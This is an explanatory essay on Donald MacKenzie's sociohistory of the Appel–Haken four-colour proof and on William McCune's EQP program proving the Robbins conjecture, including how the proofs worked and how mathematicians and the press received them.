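# Donald MacKenzie's "Slaying the Kraken" and the computer proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Robbins conjecture

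## What is "Slaying the Kraken" about?

"Slaying the Kraken: The Sociohistory of a Mathematical Proof" is a 1999 paper by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, published in *Social Studies of Science* (volume 29, pages 7 to 60). It is about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour the regions of any map on a plane so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer for a part of the work that was far too long to do by hand. The proof of the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", is a separate case. William McCune's program EQP found it in 1996.

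The kraken is a sea monster of Norwegian legend. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, quotes a verse by the graph theorist William Tutte, who greeted the news of the proof with the lines "Wolfgang Haken / Smote the Kraken", and MacKenzie's title uses the same image. The journal later printed two corrections to the paper, an erratum in 1999 and a corrigendum in 2000. MacKenzie (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives the same page numbers, 317–18, for both.

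### A sociologist's questions about proof

MacKenzie took a first degree in applied mathematics and has held a chair of sociology at Edinburgh since 1992. From 1993 to 1995 he ran a project called Studies in the Sociology of Proof with Alan Bundy, a researcher in automated reasoning. He published an article on the history of automated proof in 1995 and the book *Mechanizing Proof* in 2001. The book won the American Sociological Association's Merton Award. It has a full chapter on the four-colour theorem, as Brian Hayes noted in a review for American Scientist (2002).

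"Slaying the Kraken" is a work in the sociology of scientific knowledge, the study of how communities come to accept claims as knowledge. Sociologists in this field ask the same questions about accepted claims as about rejected ones. They ask how mathematicians came to agree that a proof is correct, rather than whether it is correct. This includes asking who checked the proof, how much of it they checked, and whose word the others took. The four-colour theorem suits this approach because mathematicians once accepted a flawed proof of it, so the soundness of the argument cannot explain their agreement. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published that proof in 1879, and it stood until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890.

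MacKenzie had already argued in *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* (1993) that mathematics is a suitable subject for sociology, even though a valid deduction might seem to leave nothing for people to settle among themselves. Part of the paper concerns floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle very large, very small and fractional numbers. Several versions competed, and the engineers who wrote the main standard had to negotiate it because no mathematical truth dictated the answer. The rest concerns proofs that a program or a hardware design is correct. In 1987 MacKenzie and his colleagues had predicted that a dispute over what counts as such a proof would end up in court, and in 1991 one did.

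Computers also interest this field because the people who automate proofs appear to have formed "cultures of proving" that differ from the culture of ordinary mathematics. MacKenzie (2003) suggested this to an audience of computer scientists at Princeton in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*. With the four-colour theorem, ordinary mathematicians had to deal with a computer's work in a proof of one of their own famous problems. Understanding what they faced requires knowing how the proof works.

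### The Appel–Haken proof

The problem dates from 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough for a map of the counties of England and asked whether the same was true of every map. No five countries can all border one another, but Wilson points out in the lecture slides *Four colours suffice* that this does not prove four colours are always enough. A map might need five colours without containing five mutual neighbours.

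Appel and Haken's proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and pick one with the fewest countries. Four colours then suffice for every map with fewer countries. Appel and Haken had to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist. Arthur Cayley had already found that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point.

For such maps some simple counting goes a long way. By Euler's formula, the number of countries plus the number of meeting points equals the number of borders plus 2. Three borders run into each meeting point and every border has two ends, so there are two-thirds as many meeting points as borders. Every border is also a side of two countries. If C₅ stands for the number of countries with five sides, and so on, these facts combine into

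4C₂ + 3C₃ + 2C₄ + C₅ − C₇ − 2C₈ − 3C₉ − … = 12.

The total is positive, so every map must contain at least one country with five sides or fewer. A configuration is an arrangement of neighbouring countries, and a set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. The two-sided country, the triangle, the quadrilateral and the pentagon make up the simplest unavoidable set.

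The other half of the argument is reducibility. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, an article in an online archive of the history of mathematics, defines a configuration as reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. A triangle is reducible because removing it would leave a smaller map that can be coloured with four colours. The triangle's neighbours use at most three of them, so one is free for the triangle when it is put back.

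A quadrilateral is harder, because its four neighbours may use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Kempe started at the red neighbour and followed the chain of red and green countries connected to it. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the quadrilateral. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on one side of the chain frees one of those colours instead. Kempe believed that two such swaps would also deal with the pentagon. Heawood showed that two swaps made at the same time can interfere with each other, which was the flaw in the 1879 proof.

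Mathematicians therefore had to replace the pentagon with larger configurations until every member of the unavoidable set was reducible. Such a set proves the theorem because the smallest counterexample would have to contain one of its configurations, which is impossible if they are all reducible.

Mathematicians prove that a set is unavoidable by a method that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented and Haken named "discharging". They give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of sides. By the equation above, the charges on a map without countries of two, three or four sides add up to 12. They then move charge between neighbours according to fixed rules, without changing the total. The set is unavoidable if any map that avoided all its configurations would end up with no positive charge anywhere, because the charges on such a map could not add up to 12.

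Wilson illustrates the method with a result that Paul Wernicke, a doctoral student in Göttingen, proved in 1904. Wernicke replaced the single pentagon with two configurations, a pair of adjacent pentagons and a pentagon next to a hexagon. If a map has neither of these, and no country with fewer than five sides, then every neighbour of a pentagon has at least seven sides. Each pentagon starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours. The pentagons drop to zero, and the hexagons stay at zero. A seven-sided country starts at −1 and would need six pentagons around it to rise above zero, but two of those pentagons would then be adjacent, which this map does not allow. Larger countries start lower and stay below zero. No country ends with a positive charge, so the charges cannot add up to 12, and Wernicke's set is therefore unavoidable.

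Larger configurations also make reducibility harder to test. In 1913 the American mathematician G. D. Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. The six countries surrounding the diamond form a ring with 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend directly into the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after some of Kempe's swaps. Sometimes deleting a few borders first gives a smaller map and leaves fewer colourings of the ring to check. But the number of colourings grows quickly with the size of the ring, reaching 7,381 for eleven countries and 199,291 for fourteen.

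### How Appel and Haken built their set

Heesch had believed since the 1940s that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed, and that it might have about ten thousand members. Haken, then a student, heard him say so in a 1948 lecture at the University of Kiel, but did not understand much of the lecture. By 1965 Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher with a mathematics degree, had written a program for Heesch that tested reducibility. They estimated that testing ten thousand configurations might take up to fifty thousand hours of computer time.

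In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found an apparent short cut. The whole theorem would follow if a single configuration with a ring of fourteen passed Dürre's kind of test. Heesch recognised the configuration as one he had listed as reducible. Rumours of a solution spread, but Shimamoto asked for a new run to be safe, and after twenty-six hours the computer showed that the configuration failed the test.

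While others collected hundreds of reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them, Haken wanted to construct the unavoidable set first, using only configurations that looked likely to be reducible. Heesch had identified three features that seem to prevent reducibility and that a person or a program can spot without a full test. Configurations that later failed the test could be replaced. Haken reasoned that one should always improve the weakest part of a plan, and he considered the unavoidable set the weakest part of everyone's plan.

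But Haken was not a programmer, and computer experts had told him that nobody could program his ideas. He said in a lecture at Illinois that he was giving up for the time being. Appel, a logician with long experience of programming, was in the audience and told him afterwards that the experts were talking nonsense. They began work together in late 1972. For about six months they used a program to try out discharging rules, changing either the rules or the program every couple of weeks. They then spent more than a year proving that their method would yield a finite unavoidable set of configurations free of two of Heesch's three obstacles, and finished the proof in late 1974. A year later they had trouble with chains of hexagons that blocked the movement of charge. To fix this, they had to either write a new program or return to pencil and paper, and they chose the latter.

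The final procedure had 487 discharging rules, and Appel and Haken worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged countries by hand. No configuration in the set had a ring of more than fourteen countries. The preprint of July 1976 listed 1,936 configurations. They then noticed that some appeared twice and others contained smaller configurations on the list, so the version the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* published in December 1977 had 1,482. They later reduced the number to 1,405.

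### Computer-assisted proof and automated theorem proving

The computer's role in the finished proof was to test configurations for reducibility. John Koch, a graduate student, devised much of the method. The testing took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken limited each configuration to ninety minutes on one model of IBM computer or thirty on a faster one, and replaced any that took longer. They estimated that a person working forty hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

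In his review, Hayes calls the computer "hardly a full intellectual partner". That is right for the published proof but a little ungenerous about the computer's role in the years before, when exploratory runs shaped the discharging rules. Wilson quotes Appel and Haken as recalling that the program often combined tricks they had given it into approaches "far more clever than those we would have tried". But they carried out the final discharging argument themselves, and a reader can follow that part of the proof without a machine.

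In a computer-assisted proof, such as Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, people design the proof and a program carries out some steps, usually checking many cases. The user of an automated theorem prover supplies axioms and a statement, and the program searches by itself for a chain of logical steps from the axioms to the statement. Appel and Haken's reducibility programs tested configurations one at a time, without searching for a proof. The two men explained in their own text why the results together prove the theorem.

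Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, makes the same distinction, treating the four-colour theorem as the classic example of automated case analysis and theorem provers as part of the automation of deduction itself. On Ochigame's account, to accept a proof by exhaustive cases, a reader should be able to understand, after some study, both the general strategy and the program that checked the cases. But a proof found by a machine may not follow any strategy that a person had in mind beforehand.

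Programs were already proving theorems of elementary logic in 1956, two decades before the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem. Mackenzie (1995), in *The automation of proof*, sorts work on automated deduction into three strands. Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted programs that imitate human deduction. Others, mostly from mathematical logic, did not care whether a program's deductions resembled a person's. People who needed to verify software and hardware tended to favour interactive systems, in which a person directs the proof. EQP comes from the second strand, while Appel and Haken's programs fall outside all three. The strands are less separate in practice because, as Ochigame points out, even programs meant to be fully automatic have depended on human insight at certain moments.

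### Haken the outsider

Much of the evidence in "Slaying the Kraken" comes from interviews that Tony Dale conducted for MacKenzie's study. Haken, the central figure in their account of how the proof was made, did not have a typical mathematician's background. MacKenzie writes that Haken had learned his mathematics from one teacher, practically without books, and had never studied many of the important areas of modern higher mathematics in depth. The teacher was presumably Karl Weise, the only professor of mathematics at Kiel when Haken was a student. Haken told Dale that mathematicians had been sceptical of his early work because he "was an outsider and engineer then".

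Haken also traced his style to this education. He attacked famous problems with elementary tools and great patience. An Illinois colleague said that mathematicians usually know when they are too deep in the forest to go on, but that is when Haken takes out a penknife and starts cutting down the trees. In 1954 he announced a solution to the problem of deciding whether a tangled loop of string is really knotted. He then reduced the Poincaré conjecture, a question about spheres in four-dimensional space, to 200 cases and settled 198 of them.

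Haken's account to Dale of the final stage best shows how he and Appel divided the work. Fifty configurations still lacked a proof of reducibility. Over the weekend of 4 July 1976, Appel ran them through the computer again, and twelve failed. Haken spent a day on those twelve and found about twenty others that could replace them. Two of these also failed, and replacing them took another day. Wilson dates the completion of the set slightly earlier, to late June, and the formal announcement to colleagues to 22 July, so Haken may have misremembered the weekend.

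The episode also explains why Appel and Haken were so confident. A failed configuration did not invalidate the proof, because they could nearly always find substitutes within days. Mistakes in the written part could also be fixed quickly. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working that July and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days. Haken saw this as a sign of "incredible stability", though a sceptic could fairly reply that 800 mistakes in 700 pages is a lot.

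Andersen (2017), in *Outsiders enabling scientific change*, uses MacKenzie's history as a philosophical case study. Scientists have long believed that the young are especially good at bringing about change, but some studies suggest that older scientists are no more resistant to it than younger ones. Andersen instead examines the effect of being an outsider, whether through age, education or something else, and argues that Haken's outsider status is central to understanding his success.

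The article criticises an account by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that members of a scientific community can be jointly committed to a belief. A member who speaks against it goes back on a commitment to colleagues, whereas an outsider never made one and is free to disagree. Andersen uses Haken's case to argue that this freedom is not the explanation of why outsiders can be effective. Haken did defy a prevailing opinion, since in 1974 Tutte, the leading authority on the subject, had written that people who pursued this approach were real optimists. But Haken himself stressed how he had learned to work, and freedom to disagree with Tutte would have been of little use to him if he had been unwilling to go through ten thousand neighbourhoods by hand.

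An outsider's background can explain only part of this success. Heesch was further outside the profession than Haken for much of his life. He lost his university post in the 1930s after objecting to Nazi labour camps and spent twenty years in school teaching and industrial work, and his low standing later made it hard for him to get money for computer time. Haken had a department at Illinois, a colleague who could program, and a computer centre that gave them all the hours they asked for. By the summer of 1976, Frank Allaire at the University of Waterloo also expected to finish a proof within months, and he had better methods for testing reducibility than Haken and Appel did. Haken's unusual training is a plausible reason why he and Appel were the first to prove the theorem, but a weaker explanation of why it was proved at all.

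## How did EQP prove the Robbins conjecture?

EQP played a larger part in proving the Robbins conjecture than the computer did in Appel and Haken's proof, because EQP found the chain of steps itself. McCune wrote the program at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre near Chicago.

### The problem

Mathematicians have long looked for short lists of equations from which all the laws of Boolean algebra follow. In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that three are enough. Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". "And" needs no symbol of its own, because "x and y" means the same as n(n(x) + n(y)). Two of Huntington's three equations also hold for the addition of ordinary numbers. Associativity, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), means that the grouping of a sum does not matter, and commutativity, x + y = y + x, means that the order does not matter either. The third is now known as Huntington's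 equation:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins, a student of Huntington's, conjectured that a shorter equation, with one "not" fewer, could take the place of Huntington's:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x (Robbins's equation).

Robbins's equation holds when + means "or" and n means "not". If x is true, then x + y and x + n(y) are both true, so their negations are both false. The sum of two false statements is false, and the outer "not" makes it true, like x. If x is false, then x + y has the same value as y, and x + n(y) has the opposite value. One of their negations is therefore true, so the sum is true, and the outer "not" makes it false, like x. An equation that holds for the values true and false holds in every Boolean algebra.

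The other direction is the hard part. A Robbins algebra is any structure that satisfies commutativity, associativity and Robbins's equation, and the conjecture is that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. Proving it means deriving Huntington's equation from those three equations, using only them and laws already derived from them. The laws x + x = x and n(n(x)) = x are obvious for "or" and "not", but nobody could derive either from Robbins's equations.

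It is not difficult to show that every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, which is based on an article by McCune. A counterexample would therefore have to be infinite. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) adds that the only known Robbins algebras were Boolean, which left mathematicians with little to form intuitions from.

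### Winker's conditions

Robbins and Huntington found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The logician Alfred Tarski later worked on the problem and gave it to many students and colleagues, who did not solve it either. In 1979 Steve Winker, a student visiting Argonne, heard of it from his adviser. Larry Wos, who had started Argonne's research on automated reasoning in the 1960s, suggested an indirect approach, in which Winker would add one more law of Boolean algebra to Robbins's equations and see whether Huntington's equation then followed.

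The law n(n(x)) = x is a good example. Suppose that it holds, and apply n to both sides of Robbins's equation:

n(n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)))) = n(x).

The left side now starts with two "nots", which cancel:

n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) = n(x).

This holds for every x, so it still holds with n(x) in place of x:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = n(n(x)).

The right side is x, so this is Huntington's equation. Bramhe and Pathak (2020), in *Automated Theorem Proving and the Robbins Conjecture*, give the same derivation in a slightly different order. Deriving n(n(x)) = x from Robbins's equations would therefore have solved the whole problem.

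Argonne's theorem provers easily showed that x + x = x would also do, and so would the existence of a zero, an element that changes nothing when added to any x. But these laws cover every x in the algebra, and they seemed no easier to derive than Huntington's equation itself. Winker looked for weaker conditions and found two that concern only a single pair of elements:

C + D = C for some C and D (the first Winker condition)

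n(C + D) = n(C) for some C and D (the second Winker condition).

The condition n(C + D) = n(C) is weaker than C + D = C. If C + D equals C, their negations are equal, but as far as anyone knew, two different elements of a Robbins algebra might have the same negation. The weaker condition is easier to derive from Robbins's equations, but getting from it to Huntington's takes more work.

According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), Winker did that remaining work by hand in the early 1980s, with some insight from theorem-prover searches. *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (McCune, 1996) starts with the result that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it has some C with C + C = C. The proof for C + D = C uses that result, and the proof for n(C + D) = n(C) uses the one for C + D = C. The only missing step was a proof that every Robbins algebra has such a pair, and nobody made significant progress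 on it for well over a decade.

In the meantime McCune's programs found their own proofs of Winker's results, in 1992 for C + D = C and in early 1996 for n(C + D) = n(C). McCune wrote in the abstract of *33 Basic Test Problems* (1997), the paper that introduced EQP, that he believed these were the first computer proofs of the two results. The second was much harder to prove. Argonne National Laboratory's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* lists run times of 1,902 seconds (about half an hour) for C + D = C and 608,688 seconds (just over seven days) for n(C + D) = n(C).

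Accounts differ on which step was the hardest. Bonacina and Stickel (2013), in *In Memory of William W. McCune (1953–2011)*, say it was the seven-day result and call the step from Robbins's equation to n(C + D) = n(C) relatively easy. This is hard to reconcile with McCune's own publications. His paper on EQP already contained both of Winker's results and still described the Robbins problem as open, so the step from Robbins's equation must have been the missing one.

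### How EQP searches for a proof

In 1988 McCune released Otter, a theorem prover that handles a much wider range of logic than EQP. He did not want to add special methods to it for sums whose order and grouping do not matter, so in the early 1990s he wrote EQP, which has those methods but works only with equations. Bonacina and Stickel recall that he wrote it with the Robbins conjecture as its goal.

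EQP proves things by contradiction. For the decisive run McCune gave it Robbins's equation together with the denial of the weaker Winker condition:

n(x + y) ≠ n(x) for all x and y.

The program then derived one equation after another from Robbins's equation. It could stop once it reached one of the form n(C + D) = n(C), where C and D could be any expressions, because that equation contradicted the denial.

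It derives new equations by substituting equals for equals, a step that researchers call paramodulation. The opening lemma in Wampler-Doty (2026), in *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*, a formal proof written for the proof assistant Isabelle, is a good small example. If one swaps the letters x and y in Robbins's equation and reorders the sums, it becomes

n(n(n(x) + y) + n(x + y)) = y.

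Now write the same equation again with other letters:

n(n(n(u) + v) + n(u + v)) = v.

Let u be n(x) + y and let v be n(x + y). The part n(n(u) + v) is then exactly the left side of the equation in x and y, so y can replace it. The result is a new equation:

n(y + n(n(x) + y + n(x + y))) = n(x + y).

The program compares the two expressions and automatically finds values of u and v that make them match, a procedure called unification.

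The example also depends on reordering sums and dropping brackets. A program that treated commutativity and associativity as ordinary equations would have to take steps for every such change and might store many versions of the same equation, since a sum of four different terms can be written in 120 ways. EQP keeps each sum in one standard form and ignores order and grouping when it looks for matches.

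The drawback is that two sums can then match in an enormous number of ways. Hurd, in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives the example of x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which match in 1,044,569 ways. McCune kept only the simplest matches, which leaves 139 in this example. This risked discarding a match that every proof needs, but it worked in practice.

Two other devices limit the search. When one side of an equation has more symbols than the other, and no letter occurs more often on the shorter side, EQP replaces the longer expression with the shorter one wherever it occurs. It uses Robbins's equation itself in this way. EQP also does not make substitutions inside an expression that an earlier substitution brought in, because it could have made the same change before that substitution.

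Even so, the equations grow longer and more numerous without end, so the user sets a maximum size and EQP deletes any equation above it. McCune (1997), in *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide*, defines size as the total number of symbols. The limit in the successful run was 70, while Robbins's equation has 13 symbols, counting the equals sign.

Choosing the limit takes some trial and error. Users are usually advised to lower it if the program runs out of memory and to raise it if the program runs out of equations to derive. Bonacina (1998), in *Mechanical proofs of the Levi commutator problem*, found that this advice can fail. On a problem in group theory, EQP ran out of memory with limits of 36, 40 and 48, but found a proof in about two and a half minutes with a limit of 49 and in one minute with a limit of 60. Bonacina tentatively suggests that, under the lower limits, EQP deleted some long equation that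 would have simplified many others.

The program also needs a rule for choosing which equations to combine next. In the Robbins search, EQP took a pair of equations, made every permitted substitution between them, stored the results and went on to another pair. Always taking the shortest pair could put off a long but necessary equation indefinitely, while always taking the oldest would use most of the program's time on equations that don't help the proof. EQP lets the user mix the two methods, and McCune set the ratio to 1, so the program alternated between the shortest pair and the oldest.

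### The run of October 1996 and the simpler proofs

EQP found the proof on 10 October 1996. The search took about eight days on an IBM RS/6000 workstation and used about 30 megabytes of memory. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), EQP produced 49,548 equations from 2,612,977 attempts at rewriting. The proof needed almost none of these equations. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* gives its length as 17 steps, later reduced to eight.

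McCune had planned a series of experiments with different size limits, different ways of choosing equations, and the restrictions on matching and substitution switched on or off. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it took fourteen searches of several days each, about five weeks of computer time in all, to find a proof. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune's remark that the work was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". McCune ran the program, looked at the output, adjusted the settings and ran it again, aiming for what he called a well-behaved search. Several of the searches eventually succeeded.

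In 1997 McCune published a simpler route. EQP had now derived the stronger condition, C + D = C, straight from Robbins's equation, so the proof no longer needed the result that had taken seven days of computing. The pair that EQP found is

C = x + x and D = n(n(x + x + x) + x),

where x can be any element. In a Boolean algebra it is clear why this works. There x + x + x is the same as x, so D is the negation of "not x or x". That statement is always true, which makes D always false, and adding something false to C changes nothing. EQP had to reach the same conclusion without being able to assume that x + x + x equals x.

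The rest of the proof goes from this one pair to laws that hold for the whole algebra. Wampler-Doty's version next constructs an element that equals its own double, uses it to obtain a zero, and then proves that x + x = x for every x. The law n(n(x)) = x follows, and a short argument that was already available then gives Huntington's equation.

EQP also proved Huntington's equation directly, without the intermediate conditions. McCune lists this proof, which came from the same search that produced C + D = C, in *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, a web page that accompanies the 1997 paper. Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, later posted a single derivation by Otter, believing that every earlier presentation had been a sequence of separate proofs. McCune's direct proof suggests that this was not quite right.

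### What people supplied and what the program found

Winker set the target and proved that reaching it would be enough. McCune wrote the program, including its methods for handling sums, and chose the settings for each run. EQP found the expressions for C and D and every step of the derivation from Robbins's equation. McCune did not know the solution beforehand and gave the program no hints about what C and D might look like.

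*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* argues that EQP used a refined form of brute-force search. The program could in principle generate any expression and any proof made of equations, and general settings such as length and age, rather than facts about Boolean algebra, determined the order in which it did so. Even if McCune built EQP with this problem in mind, the method he built in for handling order and grouping is useful for many other algebras, and most of the 33 theorems on which he tested the program came from other areas. The description of the search itself seems fair to me, but it leaves out the weeks in which McCune watched the output and changed the settings.

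The same paper stresses that EQP proved a statement that a human lemma had shown to be sufficient, not the original one. This was true in October 1996, but it matters less in hindsight because McCune's programs had proved Winker's lemmas on their own and EQP went on to derive Huntington's equation directly. However, those direct proofs came only after McCune, by searching for Winker's condition, had learned which settings worked.

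The method could also have succeeded only if the conjecture was true. If some infinite Robbins algebra were not Boolean, EQP would either have kept deriving equations or run out of those below the size limit, and McCune could not have concluded from either outcome that the conjecture was false.

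## How did the press and mathematicians receive the Robbins proof?

The proof became widely known two months after EQP found it. On 10 December 1996 the New York Times ran a front-page story by Gina Kolata headlined "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power".

### The New York Times article and McCune's corrections

Beeson quotes Kolata's opening paragraph in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, a survey of automated proof. Kolata wrote that computers were good at the grunt work of mathematics but that, perhaps until now, they had never matched the human mind at finding creative solutions to hard problems. The Argonne program, Kolata said, had found a major proof that "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it", giving computers their first toehold in pure mathematics. This was Kolata's own judgement rather than a quotation from a mathematician.

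Kolata mostly quoted the people closest to the work. Wos called the result "a sign of power, of reasoning power". McCune said he was "amazed", and Robbins, who was 81, said "I'm glad I lived long enough to see it". McCune was also the most restrained of them. In the remark Hurd quotes, he compared the computer to "just another colleague", one that often does not help.

McCune's website linked to a list of corrections, Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*. Some are minor: Tarski's first name was Alfred and he worked at Berkeley, Wos was McCune's colleague, not his supervisor, and the staff frowned on the name "Argonne Labs". Two are substantive. Kolata had written that the conjectures computers had proved before were easy, but according to the list, many of the earlier proofs were quite difficult. The other correction is that the Robbins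 theorem has a few theoretical applications, to the size of axiom systems, but no known practical ones, and the list contains no objection to the word "creative".

The correction about earlier proofs is well founded. In 1992 programs settled open questions that the mathematician Frank Bennett had posed about quasigroups, a kind of multiplication table. Otter had also found single equations that are enough to define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra, and the mathematician Kenneth Kunen later proved that no shorter ones exist. Beeson mentions a case from 1966, when someone steering an interactive prover called SAM towards a known theorem noticed that one of SAM's equations answered a related open question. The Robbins conjecture differed from these mainly in that Tarski and many others had tried and failed to prove it.

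Kolata's account also simplified the work. Burkhead (1996), in *breakthrough in AI*, an online post written the day the article appeared, quotes its statement that McCune gave EQP the conjecture on 2 October and got a proof eight days later. Those dates fit the successful run, but readers could not have known that McCune had needed fourteen searches and had kept adjusting the settings.

### Wos's comparison with chess

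Many people at the time judged computers by how well they played chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played IBM's Deep Blue in February 1996 and lost a second match to it in 1997. Between the two matches, Obermiller (1997) published a profile of Wos in The University of Chicago Magazine. Wos argued that the Robbins proof was a far bigger deal than beating a chess master, because a chess computer choosing a move solves a single problem, whereas the Argonne computer had used logic and strategy to sort through millions of possibilities over eight days.

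Chess computers also examine millions of positions, so the number of possibilities does not support Wos's view. A better argument is that every step of EQP's proof follows from earlier steps, whereas a chess program picks the move that looks best, which may turn out to be wrong.

Wos used "strategy" to mean a general rule about where a program should look next, which does not require the program to have a plan for the particular proof. When he entered the field in 1963, researchers gave a program the facts about a theorem and let it draw every conclusion it could, until the useful ones were lost among the rest. Wos first had the program prefer the simplest facts, judged by their form alone. He then required each step to involve something specific to the problem, not just general information. EQP's method of alternating between the shortest pair of equations and the oldest descends from Wos's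 preference for simple facts.

### Did EQP reason or use brute force?

Six days after the article appeared, Bill Dubuque of MIT replied to a discussion of it on sci.math, an online mathematics forum. His post, *brute-force vs. intuition* (Dubuque, 1996), repeated an essay he had written after the first Kasparov match and added that nothing new needed to be said, even after the Robbins proof.

The essay starts with chess endgames. Computers had worked out the best move in every position with only a few pieces left, and the best play often broke the rules that human experts follow. In one such ending, the white king wanders around the board more than once before its pawn can safely advance, and experts who studied the solution doubted that anyone would ever understand the reasons in detail. A database of these solutions gives the result of a position without any plan behind it. Dubuque argued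 that brute-force proofs have the same defect, and that the proof of the four-colour theorem had added "merely a single bit of information" to mathematics. He contrasted it with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is important because mathematicians can use its methods elsewhere.

His best example comes from the theory of rings, which are systems with an addition and a multiplication. The algebraist Nathan Jacobson proved that if every element x of a ring satisfies xⁿ = x for some n greater than 1, the order of multiplication in the ring doesn't matter. Theorem provers could prove this for small fixed values of n. The general theorem allows a different n for each element, and Jacobson derived it from a deep theory of how rings are built. EQP could not have taken the general theorem as input, because "for every x there is some n" is not an equation. The Robbins conjecture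 was unusually well suited to EQP, since both its assumptions and its goal are equations.

Dubuque's description fits an endgame database better than EQP. A database covers every position, whereas EQP derived only a tiny fraction of the possible equations and could have missed a proof that existed. EQP also produced a derivation that people could follow line by line, rather than a single bit, and that derivation covers every Robbins algebra, including any infinite one.

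However, the search used general settings such as length and age, and nothing in it resembled an idea about why the conjecture should be true. Beeson compares the process to shovelling a lot of dirt and gravel to find a diamond.

Kolata and Dubuque disagree less than they seem to, because Kolata's sentence about creativity concerns the finished proof, while Dubuque was more interested in what mathematicians can learn from a proof. If a person had found EQP's proof, other mathematicians would have assumed that some insight had led to its odd expressions and asked what it was, but EQP found them without any such insight. "Reasoning" is a fair word for a program that finds a long chain of valid deductions by itself, but "creative" is harder to defend, because people usually apply it to how someone arrived at a result as well as to the result.

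Some mathematicians reacted to the proof by asking whether people had ever tried their hardest to solve the problem. Beeson recalls that these discussions were generally short-lived, since Tarski had studied the problem and none of the critics could find a proof of their own. This is a reasonable answer, although a problem can stay open for sixty years partly because few people are working on it at any one time. Wos thought that some of his colleagues were just defensive. "People don't want to think any machine can do something they can't do," he told Obermiller. He expected such programs to assist mathematicians rather than replace them.

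### Making the proof readable

McCune and several outside mathematicians checked the proof by hand, but a reader can confirm every line of a proof without seeing why it works. EQP's proof is especially hard to read because a single step may reorder a long sum, match part of it with another equation, and substitute an expression full of nested "nots".

Branden Fitelson, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was among the first to work through the proof. He used Mathematica, a symbolic calculation program that can carry out its substitutions and display the results. His notebook, *Proof of Robbins' Conjecture*, dates from 20 January 1997, little more than three months after EQP's run. His article *Using Mathematica to Understand the Computer Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* followed in 1998.

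Other researchers reorganised the proof. Marciszewski lists a version produced with ILF, a system that restructures proofs from several theorem provers to make them more readable. Bernd Dahn published a revised proof. Grabowski's *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (2001) combined it with results by McCune and Huntington in a formal proof for the Mizar library of computer-checked mathematics. Veroff's 2002 derivation came from Otter, so it was no more a human explanation than EQP's direct proof.

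Louis Kauffman tried a different approach. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, rewrote both Boolean algebra and the conjecture in a new notation so that people could fill in the computer's proof and understand it. He argued that a change of notation can matter as much as a change of language. A simple example shows how much difference notation can make. If [x] stands for n(x), and writing two expressions side by side means adding them, then Robbins's equation

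n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

becomes

[[xy][x[y]]] = x.

The plus signs are gone, and a reader can see at a glance which "not" covers which part. This helps in a proof with much longer expressions than these.

Kauffman also claimed that the subject had until then been accessible only to computers. Several people had followed the proof by early 1997, so the claim is more plausible if he meant understanding the proof rather than just following it. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, mathematicians and logicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained "little insight into the nature of the problem", and every proof known by 2000 was based on EQP's. The entry is adapted from an article by McCune, who had no reason to play down his own result.

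This supports Dubuque's point about insight. A reader can see why EQP's expressions for C and D behave as they should in a Boolean algebra, but the proof gives no general reason why every algebra that satisfies Robbins's shorter equation must be Boolean. An explanation like Jacobson's would derive the result from some broader theory, and by 2000 nobody had found such an explanation.

### How important was the theorem?

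Bonacina and Stickel recall in *In Memory of William W. McCune (1953–2011)* that researchers in automated reasoning "reacted with awe" to the proof, and that it brought their field unprecedented visibility. They regard it as fulfilling one of the earliest dreams of artificial intelligence, a machine that proves theorems human experts could not.

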